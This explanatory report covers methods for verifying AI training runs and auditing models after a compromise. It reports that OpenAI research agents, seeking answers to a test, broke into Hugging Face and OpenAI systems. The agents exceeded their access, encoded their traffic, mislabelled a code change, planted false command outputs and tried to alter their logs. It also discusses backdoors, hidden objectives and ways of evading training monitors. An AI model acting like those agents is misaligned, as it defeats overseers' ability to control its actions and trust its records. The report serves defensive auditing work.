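The check would need no tolerance if the repeated computation matched the original exactly. One way to get an exact match is to use the same kind of hardware and force the software to add numbers in a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reported that this slowed the training of a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs by 1.6% to 8.2%. The slowdown can be much larger when several GPUs share the work of each layer, a common arrangement for large models, because the existing settings for repeatable results then reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by 64% to 89%.

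The company Gensyn went further and trained a model whose training steps anyone can repeat exactly on different hardware. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has 1.61 billion weights. Gensyn's software adds numbers in the same order on every machine, even where another order would be faster. It also treats extremely small numbers as zero on every machine, because Apple's GPUs do so and the others have to match them. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence. The order of the training data is fixed in a similar way, so a single computer can reconstruct the batches that a whole cluster processed.

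Gensyn published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. No single volunteer could repeat the whole run on an ordinary computer, so the plan is for many people to check a few steps each. A company that keeps its models secret could use the same method internally, but it would have to design its training software for this from the start. Gensyn's model is also small, and exact repetition would be much harder to engineer across a cluster of thousands of GPUs.

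Hawkeye requires no changes to the training software. Badash and colleagues worked out how three generations of NVIDIA GPUs round and order their additions, then wrote a program that imitates them on a CPU. It reproduced large matrix multiplications exactly in every test. The checker only needs to know which GPU did the original work. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the computation in training but not all of it, and CPUs are far slower than GPUs, so Hawkeye is probably most useful for settling disputes about a small part of a run.

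### How many segments to check

Repeating every segment would take as much computation as the original run, so a checker would normally repeat only a random sample. Suppose a run has 10,000 segments and an intruder altered 10 of them. Each check repeats one segment chosen at random from all 10,000, and repeating an altered segment always exposes the change.

A single check misses the altered segments with probability 9,990/10,000, or 0.999. The chance that k checks all miss is 0.999ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one altered segment is:

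P = 1 − 0.999ᵏ

With 500 checks, this is 39%, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000. A checker who never picks the same segment twice would need about 2,600. That still means repeating a quarter of the run, which would be very expensive for a model that cost $100 million to train.

The chance of detecting tampering depends heavily on how many segments the intruder altered. If 1,000 of the 10,000 segments were altered, checking 29 at random would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only one was altered, 3,000 random checks would catch it about a quarter of the time. Random checking is therefore good at catching tampering that goes on for weeks but likely to miss a single brief change.

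The developer also has to keep the choice of segments secret until it has stored the results somewhere the intruder can't edit. Otherwise the intruder could avoid tampering with the segments due for checking, or correct those segments' records beforehand.

### From proof-of-learning to cheaper records

In 2021, Jia and colleagues formalized recomputation as a method called proof-of-learning. The trainer logs which data went into each batch and saves the weights at intervals, and an honest verifier repeats some of the steps. They intended the method for disputes over stolen models and for checking work done by untrusted machines. They argued that forging a log by working backwards from the finished weights takes at least as much computing as training the model. This deters someone who wants credit for training they never did, but it is less of an obstacle to an intruder who alters a real run,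 because the victim's cluster does the computing.

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit extended the idea to international agreements on AI. Under this proposal, chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights for inspectors to collect, and developers would keep enough information to show how training had produced it. Governments would also track the supply of chips so that nobody could secretly gather enough for a large run.

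Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud then looked in the models for evidence that takes less computation to check. A language model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on, so a checkpoint contains clues about its recent training data. A verifier can compare those clues with the data the developer declared. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) point out the main weakness: signs of the declared data do not rule out extra, undeclared data. This gap is serious because a few hundred documents can be enough to create a simple backdoor.

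### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's own system records every step and repeats about 1% of them while training is still running. The repeats happen on the trainer's machines, so the verifier doesn't need a cluster. For each step, the system:

1. records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch of data
2. lets the training program carry out the step, then records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state
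3. computes a random number from the records so far, which decides whether to repeat the step
4. if so, runs the declared training program again, compares the results, and records one randomly chosen weight from each version.

The random number depends on results that are already in the record, so the trainer can't know beforehand which steps will be repeated. Each entry also contains a signature made with a single-use key and the hash of the previous entry, so changing an old entry would break the chain of hashes.

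The system multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrower matrix to produce a much smaller set of numbers called a sketch, because hashing all the weights at every step would be slow. Liu and Sharma prove that a change to the weights can leave the sketch unchanged only if it affects more than a certain number of weights, which gives the comparison of randomly chosen weights a better chance of finding it. That number can still be a tiny share of the total in a model with billions of weights, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the proof's worst-case guarantee.

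The verifier needs the record, the starting weights and optimizer state, the final checkpoint, and the hash of the declared training program. The verifier can then confirm that every step began where the last one ended, that the random choices were genuine, and that the final checkpoint belongs to this run. The verifier can also check whether a particular text was in the training data. In Liu and Sharma's tests, one processor core was enough for verification, and memory use did not grow with the length of the record.

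#### What it detects

The most detailed tests of altered checkpoints used a model with 100 million weights. Liu and Sharma changed different parts of the model by relative amounts ranging from one part in 100,000 to one part in 10. They counted a change as detected if the sketch moved by more than one part in 100,000. The undetected changes had almost no effect on the model's output scores and never altered its top predictions. They also tried training a model to evade the sketch while behaving differently on chosen text, but the sketch detected every version they report.

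These are good results, but the comparison of output scores used only six artificial inputs, so it provides little evidence about a change that takes effect only after a rare trigger. This limitation hardly matters for checkpoints that the trainer officially releases, because the record also contains an ordinary hash of the whole file.

With 1% of steps repeated, the system also almost always detected text that had been added, removed or replaced without being declared, in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. Liu and Sharma spread the altered text evenly over the run, so there were many chances for a randomly repeated step to contain it. If a change affects 300 steps, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of them is repeated, compared with 1% for a change to a single step.

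#### What it costs and whom it trusts

For a model with 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. At 19%, a 30-day run would take nearly six days longer. The system did not otherwise affect training, and in a short test the loss was identical with and without it. Nobody has measured these increases for a model the size of the largest *K2-Horizon* model, which has about 186 times as many weights.

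Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer may be dishonest and may control the training script, data, memory and storage. They trust the verifier and the attestor, a small program on the trainer's machine that signs the records. They scrambled the attestor's code to make it hard to understand, and they assume that the trainer can't modify or imitate the attestor or extract its code. As a test, they asked an AI agent to produce a false record that would pass, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. They acknowledge that this was not a full professional audit.

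If a cluster is compromised, the main worry is the attestor. An administrator controls the machine it runs on and may have weeks to study the attestor, with better tools than one AI agent had. The theory behind the system allows a stronger attestor that proves its own work cryptographically, but Liu and Sharma chose the scrambled program because it is faster. Running the attestor in protected hardware might be a reasonable compromise.

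The verifier also has to examine the starting weights. This is fairly easy when a run starts from random numbers, but fine-tuning starts from an existing model, and a backdoor already in that model would pass into the new one without breaking any rule.

### SENTINEL

Some groups want to train models on internet-connected computers owned by many different people. A large model won't fit on one of these machines, so each holds only a few consecutive layers, called a stage. During a training step, each stage passes its results, called activations, to the next, and gradients then travel back through the stages. One machine that sends false results can spoil the work of every stage after it.

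Mohaghegh Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, place trusted verifiers between the stages. A verifier doesn't repeat any calculation. It keeps a running average of what honest machines have been sending and looks for messages that are too far from it. For activations, the update is:

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × average of the current messages

The verifier compares each message with this average in four ways, including the typical size of the difference and how many numbers have the opposite sign. It sets limits based on the spread of recent honest messages and adjusts them to keep false alarms rare. A machine is banned after five violations, or immediately if its message is more than 100 times over the limit. A hundred clean steps cancel one violation, so a brief fault won't necessarily get an honest machine banned.

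Verifiers can run this on ordinary processors because it takes little computation. The alternative is to have a second machine duplicate all the work, which catches every attack but halves the speed of training.

#### How well it works

Mohaghegh Dolatabadi and colleagues measure detection with an F1 score, which combines the share of banned machines that were malicious with the share of malicious machines that were banned. In their main tests, they trained a model with 600 million weights on 128 machines and made a quarter of the machines in each stage malicious. Against 12 kinds of altered activations, the scores ranged from 88% to 100%. The worst of these attacks ruined the model when SENTINEL wasn't used, but with SENTINEL the final loss was close to that of an undisturbed run.

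It was less consistent with gradients, where four of the 12 kinds of alteration went completely undetected. Those four did limited damage, raising the final loss from about 3.82 to between 3.89 and 3.99. This broadly fits the paper's mathematical analysis, in which attackers who stay under the limits can move the result only in proportion to those limits.

The paper's conclusion gives an F1 score above 85% for models with up to 4 billion weights, although some of its results are lower. The 600-million-weight model scored 87% to 90% when attackers used a mixture of methods, but the 4-billion-weight model, trained on 176 machines, scored 79.6%. Nearly all the machines banned in that run were malicious, but almost a third of the malicious ones were never banned. Training still worked fairly well, with a final loss of 3.71 compared with 3.67 in an undisturbed run. All these runs lasted only about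 5,000 steps.

#### Its assumptions

SENTINEL needs more honest participants than *Training Witnesses* does. The verifiers, the machines that hold the first and last layers, and more than half the machines in every stage must be honest. The first 1,000 steps must run entirely on honest machines so that the verifiers can learn what normal messages look like. The method works best when attackers act independently, although in tests it kept working until more than 60% of them were coordinating.

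These assumptions suit a project that owns a few machines and recruits volunteers for the rest. They could also suit a company that worries about a handful of compromised or faulty machines in its own cluster. They fail if an intruder controls the orchestration software, because the intruder could probably start or change the verifiers with the same commands that start the training jobs.

SENTINEL also targets sabotage. Mohaghegh Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the threats they did not address.

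### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof is mathematical evidence that a computation was carried out correctly, which someone can check without repeating the computation or seeing the private data. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines a proof of training as one that shows a model was trained correctly on a committed dataset, without revealing anything else about the model or the data. A committed dataset is one whose fingerprint the developer has already published.

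Such a proof doesn't require anyone to trust the trainer or its machines. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a trainer who swapped in unapproved data, skipped an update or changed the settings would have almost no chance of producing a valid proof. A trainer could still produce a valid proof if the committed dataset contained poisoned data.

The main problem is the proofs' computational overhead. *zkDL* (2023), which describes itself as the first such proof for deep learning, dealt with models that are tiny by current standards. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares later systems, including VeriLoRA, which proves a step of low-rank fine-tuning. This kind of fine-tuning keeps the original weights fixed and changes only a small add-on. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the computational overhead of an earlier system, Kaizen,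 and introduces a new system.

| System | What it proves | Model | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | One training step | 10 million weights | Under a second |
| Kaizen | One training step | VGG-11, an image recognition network | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One step of low-rank fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion weights | 2 to 4 minutes |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | One step of low-rank fine-tuning | Size not reported | 17 to 31 seconds |
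| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on chosen text | 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 41 to 59 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on chosen text | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |

The times are only roughly comparable, because the systems use different hardware, security levels and amounts of text. VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long to prove a step as a GPU takes to perform it. At four minutes a step, proving a modest fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take nearly three days. Pretraining a large model can take hundreds of thousands of steps, and each step changes all the weights.

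Memory is another limit. When Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA on a 13-billion-weight model with 2,048 tokens of text, it needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte GPU has. The proof took 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte GPU.

Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation needed to prove training by proving only how well the finished model scores. The developer first commits to the finished weights, so it can't adjust the model to suit the test. An auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well those weights score on it. This proof takes the same amount of computation however long the training lasted. It is useful protection against falsified scores, but it can't show how the weights were produced, so a backdoored model could pass with a genuine score. The published proving times cover only the main operations inside the model, so a complete proof may take longer.

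Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues explain that these proofs also require exact arithmetic, so the model must first be converted to a different number format. The proof then covers a close approximation of the training step, but not the rounded calculation that the GPU actually performed.

One proposed design would check the arithmetic that the GPUs actually perform. The developer would commit to the data, the starting weights and the model's structure, then publish hashes of intermediate results during training. The auditor's devices would record hashes of the traffic between machines. Without this second record, the developer could invent a consistent set of records for a computation that never took place. The auditor would pick steps at random, and the developer would rerun them and prove that the results matched the hashes.

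Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights. An earlier estimate for zero-knowledge training put the increase at about 500,000 times. Most of the saving comes from proving only a sample of the work. The new figure is a projection. The researchers expect a working prototype to take about three years, and they list 13 unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include many of the largest models.

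*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* favors plain recomputation for now. Its design repeats randomly chosen parts of the recorded work on isolated machines, with zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative if they improve. Recomputation also seems better for a developer checking its own cluster. The developer can let its own checkers see the weights, so it has little need for a method that hides them, and repeating a step on a clean machine takes about as much compute as the original step. Zero-knowledge proofs make more sense when the checker is a regulator, a customer or a rival government that the developer will not trust with its model.

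## Audits after a suspected compromise

Developers can rarely afford to repeat a whole training run, so when they discover an intruder, they first have to narrow the search for tampering. Investigators need to answer four questions, which depend on different records.

| Question | Records that help | Common gap |
|---|---|---|
| What could the intruder write to? | Logins, account permissions, a list of exposed credentials | Stolen credentials that nobody has found |
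| What did they write? | Storage and administration logs, records of programs run on each machine, file hashes | Changes made directly on a machine |
| Which runs used it? | Job requests, digests of the images fetched, lists of data files read | Requests that identify files only by name |
| Which checkpoint is the last that can be trusted? | Dated hashes stored outside the cluster, the earliest sign of intrusion | An intrusion that began earlier than anyone realized |

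What an intruder could access, and when, determines what an audit must search. OpenAI's agents, for example, had administrator rights over a package store from 26 June 2026 until the company took it offline on 5 July, so every package in the store was suspect, even though nobody reported finding an altered one.

No single log covers an intrusion through compromised cluster software. The security company Elastic recommends combining records from individual machines with the audit logs of Kubernetes and the cloud provider. Machine records can show a program collecting credentials, and audit logs can show someone using those credentials elsewhere. These records may not identify the intruder, because commands run through a hijacked program appear under that program's legitimate account.

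Logs stored on the compromised cluster are weak evidence because an administrator may be able to edit or delete them. Copying each entry immediately to append-only storage under a separate account protects the entries already copied, but an intruder could still stop the logging or send false entries.

### What Hugging Face checked

Hugging Face first reported the intrusion on 16 July, three days after it ended, and published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

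The investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents. The agents had directed the attack from a hijacked server outside Hugging Face, and the company retrieved some of their logs from that server while stopping the intrusion. Investigators then matched those logs with records from the company's own systems, according to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

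The agents had also encoded much of their traffic. The Italian technology company noze reports in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* that an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after working out the encoding. So an early search that finds little is not very reassuring.

To read so many records quickly, Hugging Face used AI. It first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but their safety restrictions blocked much of the work (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines. Hugging Face says this cut the analysis from days to hours and kept stolen credentials in-house. It advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one.

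| Item | Wording on 16 July | Finding on 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Public models, datasets and Spaces (hosted applications) | "no evidence of tampering" | Agents accessed five datasets; no others affected, and no models or Spaces |
| Container images and published packages | "verified clean" | They matched their expected digests |
| Source code | No separate finding | No unauthorized commits, branches or workflow changes |
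| Database behind the dataset service | No separate finding | Agents read it but never wrote to it |

The two phrases from 16 July mean different things. "Verified clean" means that a check was completed, which the later report describes as a comparison with expected digests. That is strong evidence if the intruder could not also change the expected digests. "No evidence of tampering" is weaker because it depends on where the investigators looked. Users also change their own public models and datasets often, so Hugging Face probably had no single set of approved hashes to compare them with.

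By 27 July the company was saying more firmly that no other public models or datasets "were affected", but in the same summary it described the actions as those it was "able to recover".

The finding on source code, as noze summarizes it, is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later account. OpenAI reports that agents proposed a change to a private Hugging Face repository, which triggered an automated workflow that ran code before someone closed the proposal and deleted the branch. Wijk and colleagues add that the agent had given its change an innocuous and inaccurate description. The finding and OpenAI's account could both be correct if Hugging Face was describing what remained after the cleanup. An audit should report a repository's history as well as its present state, because a change that existed for an hour could have affected a job that ran during that hour.

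The agents' behavior gives some further reassurance. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the report, told Forlini that every destructive command the agents sent to the cloud service used a setting that only simulates the result. The agents were looking for answers to a test and had little reason to damage anything. But Carreira's statement covers only cloud commands, and the same agents created programs and changed code elsewhere.

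When noze wrote its summary, no outside forensic team had confirmed Hugging Face's findings. OpenAI's August report supports much of the sequence of events, but it does not describe an independent check of the public models and datasets.

### The outside review at OpenAI

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine how its agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the reviewers free access to its models, and they used roughly $400,000 of it for their analysis.

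OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The review covered the agents' instructions, actions, reasoning, cooperation and attempts at concealment. It did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of OpenAI's investigation and repairs. It was therefore not meant to establish whether anyone had altered weights, checkpoints or training data.

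OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published review. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 and withheld some figures and some details of how it had trained and used the main model. Wijk and colleagues state that nothing OpenAI removed was important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. They acknowledge that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting reviewers affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

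The reviewers got better evidence by asking for more. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some of the earlier ones. To see what was still missing, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board, but that they could see only a little over 90% because individual transcripts had gaps.

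A developer could copy this test by picking files at random from a checkpoint directory and looking for the job that wrote each one. A file with no matching job would point to a gap in the logs or a write that bypassed them.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the reviewers delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes, and an early chart omitted a large amount of data. The same model powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The reviewers noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught any. Using an unrelated model, as Hugging Face did, avoids this conflict of interest.

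### When finding nothing means something

A search that finds no tampering is only as informative as its chance of finding tampering that did occur. Suppose investigators initially think there is a probability p that an intruder altered a file. Their check would detect a real change with probability d and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the remaining probability of tampering is:

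P = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If the probability of tampering is 10% before a check, and the check would catch half of all changes, a clean result lowers the probability to 5.3%. If the check would catch 99% of changes, a clean result lowers it to 0.1%. A check that could not have detected the tampering leaves the probability at 10%, regardless of how long the investigators spent on it.

Comparing a container image with a digest that the intruder could not reach has a probability close to 1 of detecting tampering with the image. The probability that a log search will detect tampering is usually unknown, particularly when the intruder could edit the log. Running several searches helps less than it seems to if they all depend on the same log.

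The review at OpenAI shows how to report doubt about whether records have been altered. The agents had sometimes tried to edit or delete messages on their board, but Wijk and colleagues saw no attempt succeed. They thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the copy they studied, partly because the agents had little reason to. But they could not rule out changes, because OpenAI made that copy on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster that ran the store, and the reviewers had no transcripts of that takeover.

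Agents had also planted false command outputs in some transcripts, which raised a similar problem. The cases the reviewers found were small experiments, but if other agents had gone further and hidden it well, the transcripts might not show it. The reviewers argue that they would then have expected to see some attempts of intermediate skill as well, and they saw none. This argument is reasonable but weaker than a comparison with an untouched copy.

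### Auditing the model itself

If the records are inconclusive, investigators can examine the model itself. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish behavioral evaluations, which check for suspicious outputs, from weight analysis, which checks for malicious patterns inside the model. Related methods examine the model's activity, the numbers it computes while processing text. For instance, a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network, separates this activity into patterns, some of which correspond to recognizable ideas. An auditor can then see which ideas are active when the model gives a strange answer.

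Researchers test these methods with blind audits, in which one team plants a flaw and another team searches for it without knowing what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known blind audit at Anthropic. The researchers trained a model on documents describing invented flaws in the programs that score answers during training, then taught it to exploit some of those flaws. The model learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed the scoring programs would reward, including things it had never practiced.

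Four teams had three days to investigate. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, behavioral tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed. Because only one team worked this way, nobody can tell how much of its failure was due to the limited access. All four teams examined the same flawed model, so the exercise does not show how often auditors would wrongly report a hidden objective in a clean one.

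A developer investigating its own cluster would have the same access as the successful teams, but an intruder might have removed the poisoned documents from storage after the model had trained on them. A search of the training data is therefore reliable only if the stored data still matches hashes recorded when the run used it.

Automated auditors did less well on the same model. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a single AI investigator identified the hidden objective 13% of the time, and that combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. In the formula above, a clean result from a method with that success rate would lower a 10% suspicion only to about 6%. Another agent in the paper, which held many short conversations with each model, found seven of ten planted behaviors.

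*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors that it would not admit to when asked. The behaviors included secret geopolitical loyalties, which are close to what an intruder might want. The AI investigator did best with tools that used only the model's outputs, such as a second model that wrote varied prompts. Tools for examining the model's internals sometimes helped, but some that worked well on their own did not make the investigator more successful. Success also varied greatly with the method used to train the behavior into the model, and a real investigator would not know that method.

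Backdoors need a different search, because the auditor has to find the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that does not need to be given the trigger or the backdoor's behavior. Poisoned models tend to memorize the poisoned examples, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data. It then checks whether these fragments cause unusual patterns in the model's outputs and attention. The scanner needs the model's weights, which a developer has. It is better suited to a backdoor with a fixed response than to one that produces varied, subtly insecure code.

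In all these exercises, researchers chose the flaws and usually knew which methods the auditors would use. A skilled attacker could test a planted model against the published methods before installing it. An audit can give investigators a clear lead, but a clean result is not enough by itself to restore trust in a checkpoint.

### Restoring, retraining or retiring a model

Restoring an earlier checkpoint is the easiest complete remedy if investigators can date the intrusion. The checkpoint has to predate the intruder's first chance to change the run, which may be long before the first alert. At OpenAI, agents first held administrator rights over the package store on 26 June and replaced a cached image from 9 July onwards, but the alert that led to the main response came on 19 July. A developer whose training run took packages from such a store would have to restore a checkpoint from before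 26 June, unless it could show that those packages were unaltered. OpenAI has not reported that any run used an altered package.

If an intruder gains access on day 20 of a 60-day run and the developer notices on day 50, returning to the day-20 checkpoint discards 30 days of work, and starting again discards 50. If investigators later find that the intruder arrived on day 12, the developer loses another eight days. Developers therefore benefit from establishing the date before restarting, and from choosing an older checkpoint if the evidence is weak.

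The developer also has to resume with clean data, code and container images, or the restored run will pick up the same fault. The older checkpoint should match a hash recorded outside the cluster.

The developer may be able to save the discarded work by recomputing the segments between day 20 and day 50 on clean machines, with verified code and data. This takes about as much computing as training those 30 days again, but it can finish sooner because each segment starts from a saved checkpoint, so many groups of machines can work at once. If every segment matches the original, the developer can keep the run. Otherwise, the developer can restart from the checkpoint just before the first segment that doesn't match.

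Retraining from the beginning makes sense when investigators cannot date the intrusion, or when the intruder could have changed the original dataset. It is the most expensive option and still fails if the new run uses the poisoned data. Extra training on clean data costs much less, but it removes some backdoors and leaves others intact, so it is not a substitute for returning to a trusted checkpoint.

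OpenAI chose to retire its research model because of the behavior the model had learned. No one had reported an unauthorized change to its weights. OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies it could find from their original locations, and began replacing the encryption keys. Keeping a restricted copy preserves evidence that would be lost if the checkpoints were deleted.

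Locking the model also prevented Wijk and colleagues from questioning it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not question it either. The reviewers had to work from transcripts of what the model had already done. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping one copy on an isolated machine where approved auditors can test it.

Developers also have to retire models derived from the suspect one, as OpenAI did. The link can be indirect, because developers also train models on text written by other models. The METR and Redwood review did not cover whether the research model might eventually have contributed to OpenAI's products in this way. A developer can trace such links only if it recorded which model generated each dataset.

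Developers will sometimes keep using a model despite some remaining doubt. They can then rely on what Banerjee and Aarne call AI control, which means monitoring a model in use and blocking harmful actions without assuming that the model is trustworthy. Continuing to use the model this way is sensible if it summarizes documents under supervision, but unwise if it writes security software or helps train its successor, because a single missed action could spread the damage to systems the intruder never reached.
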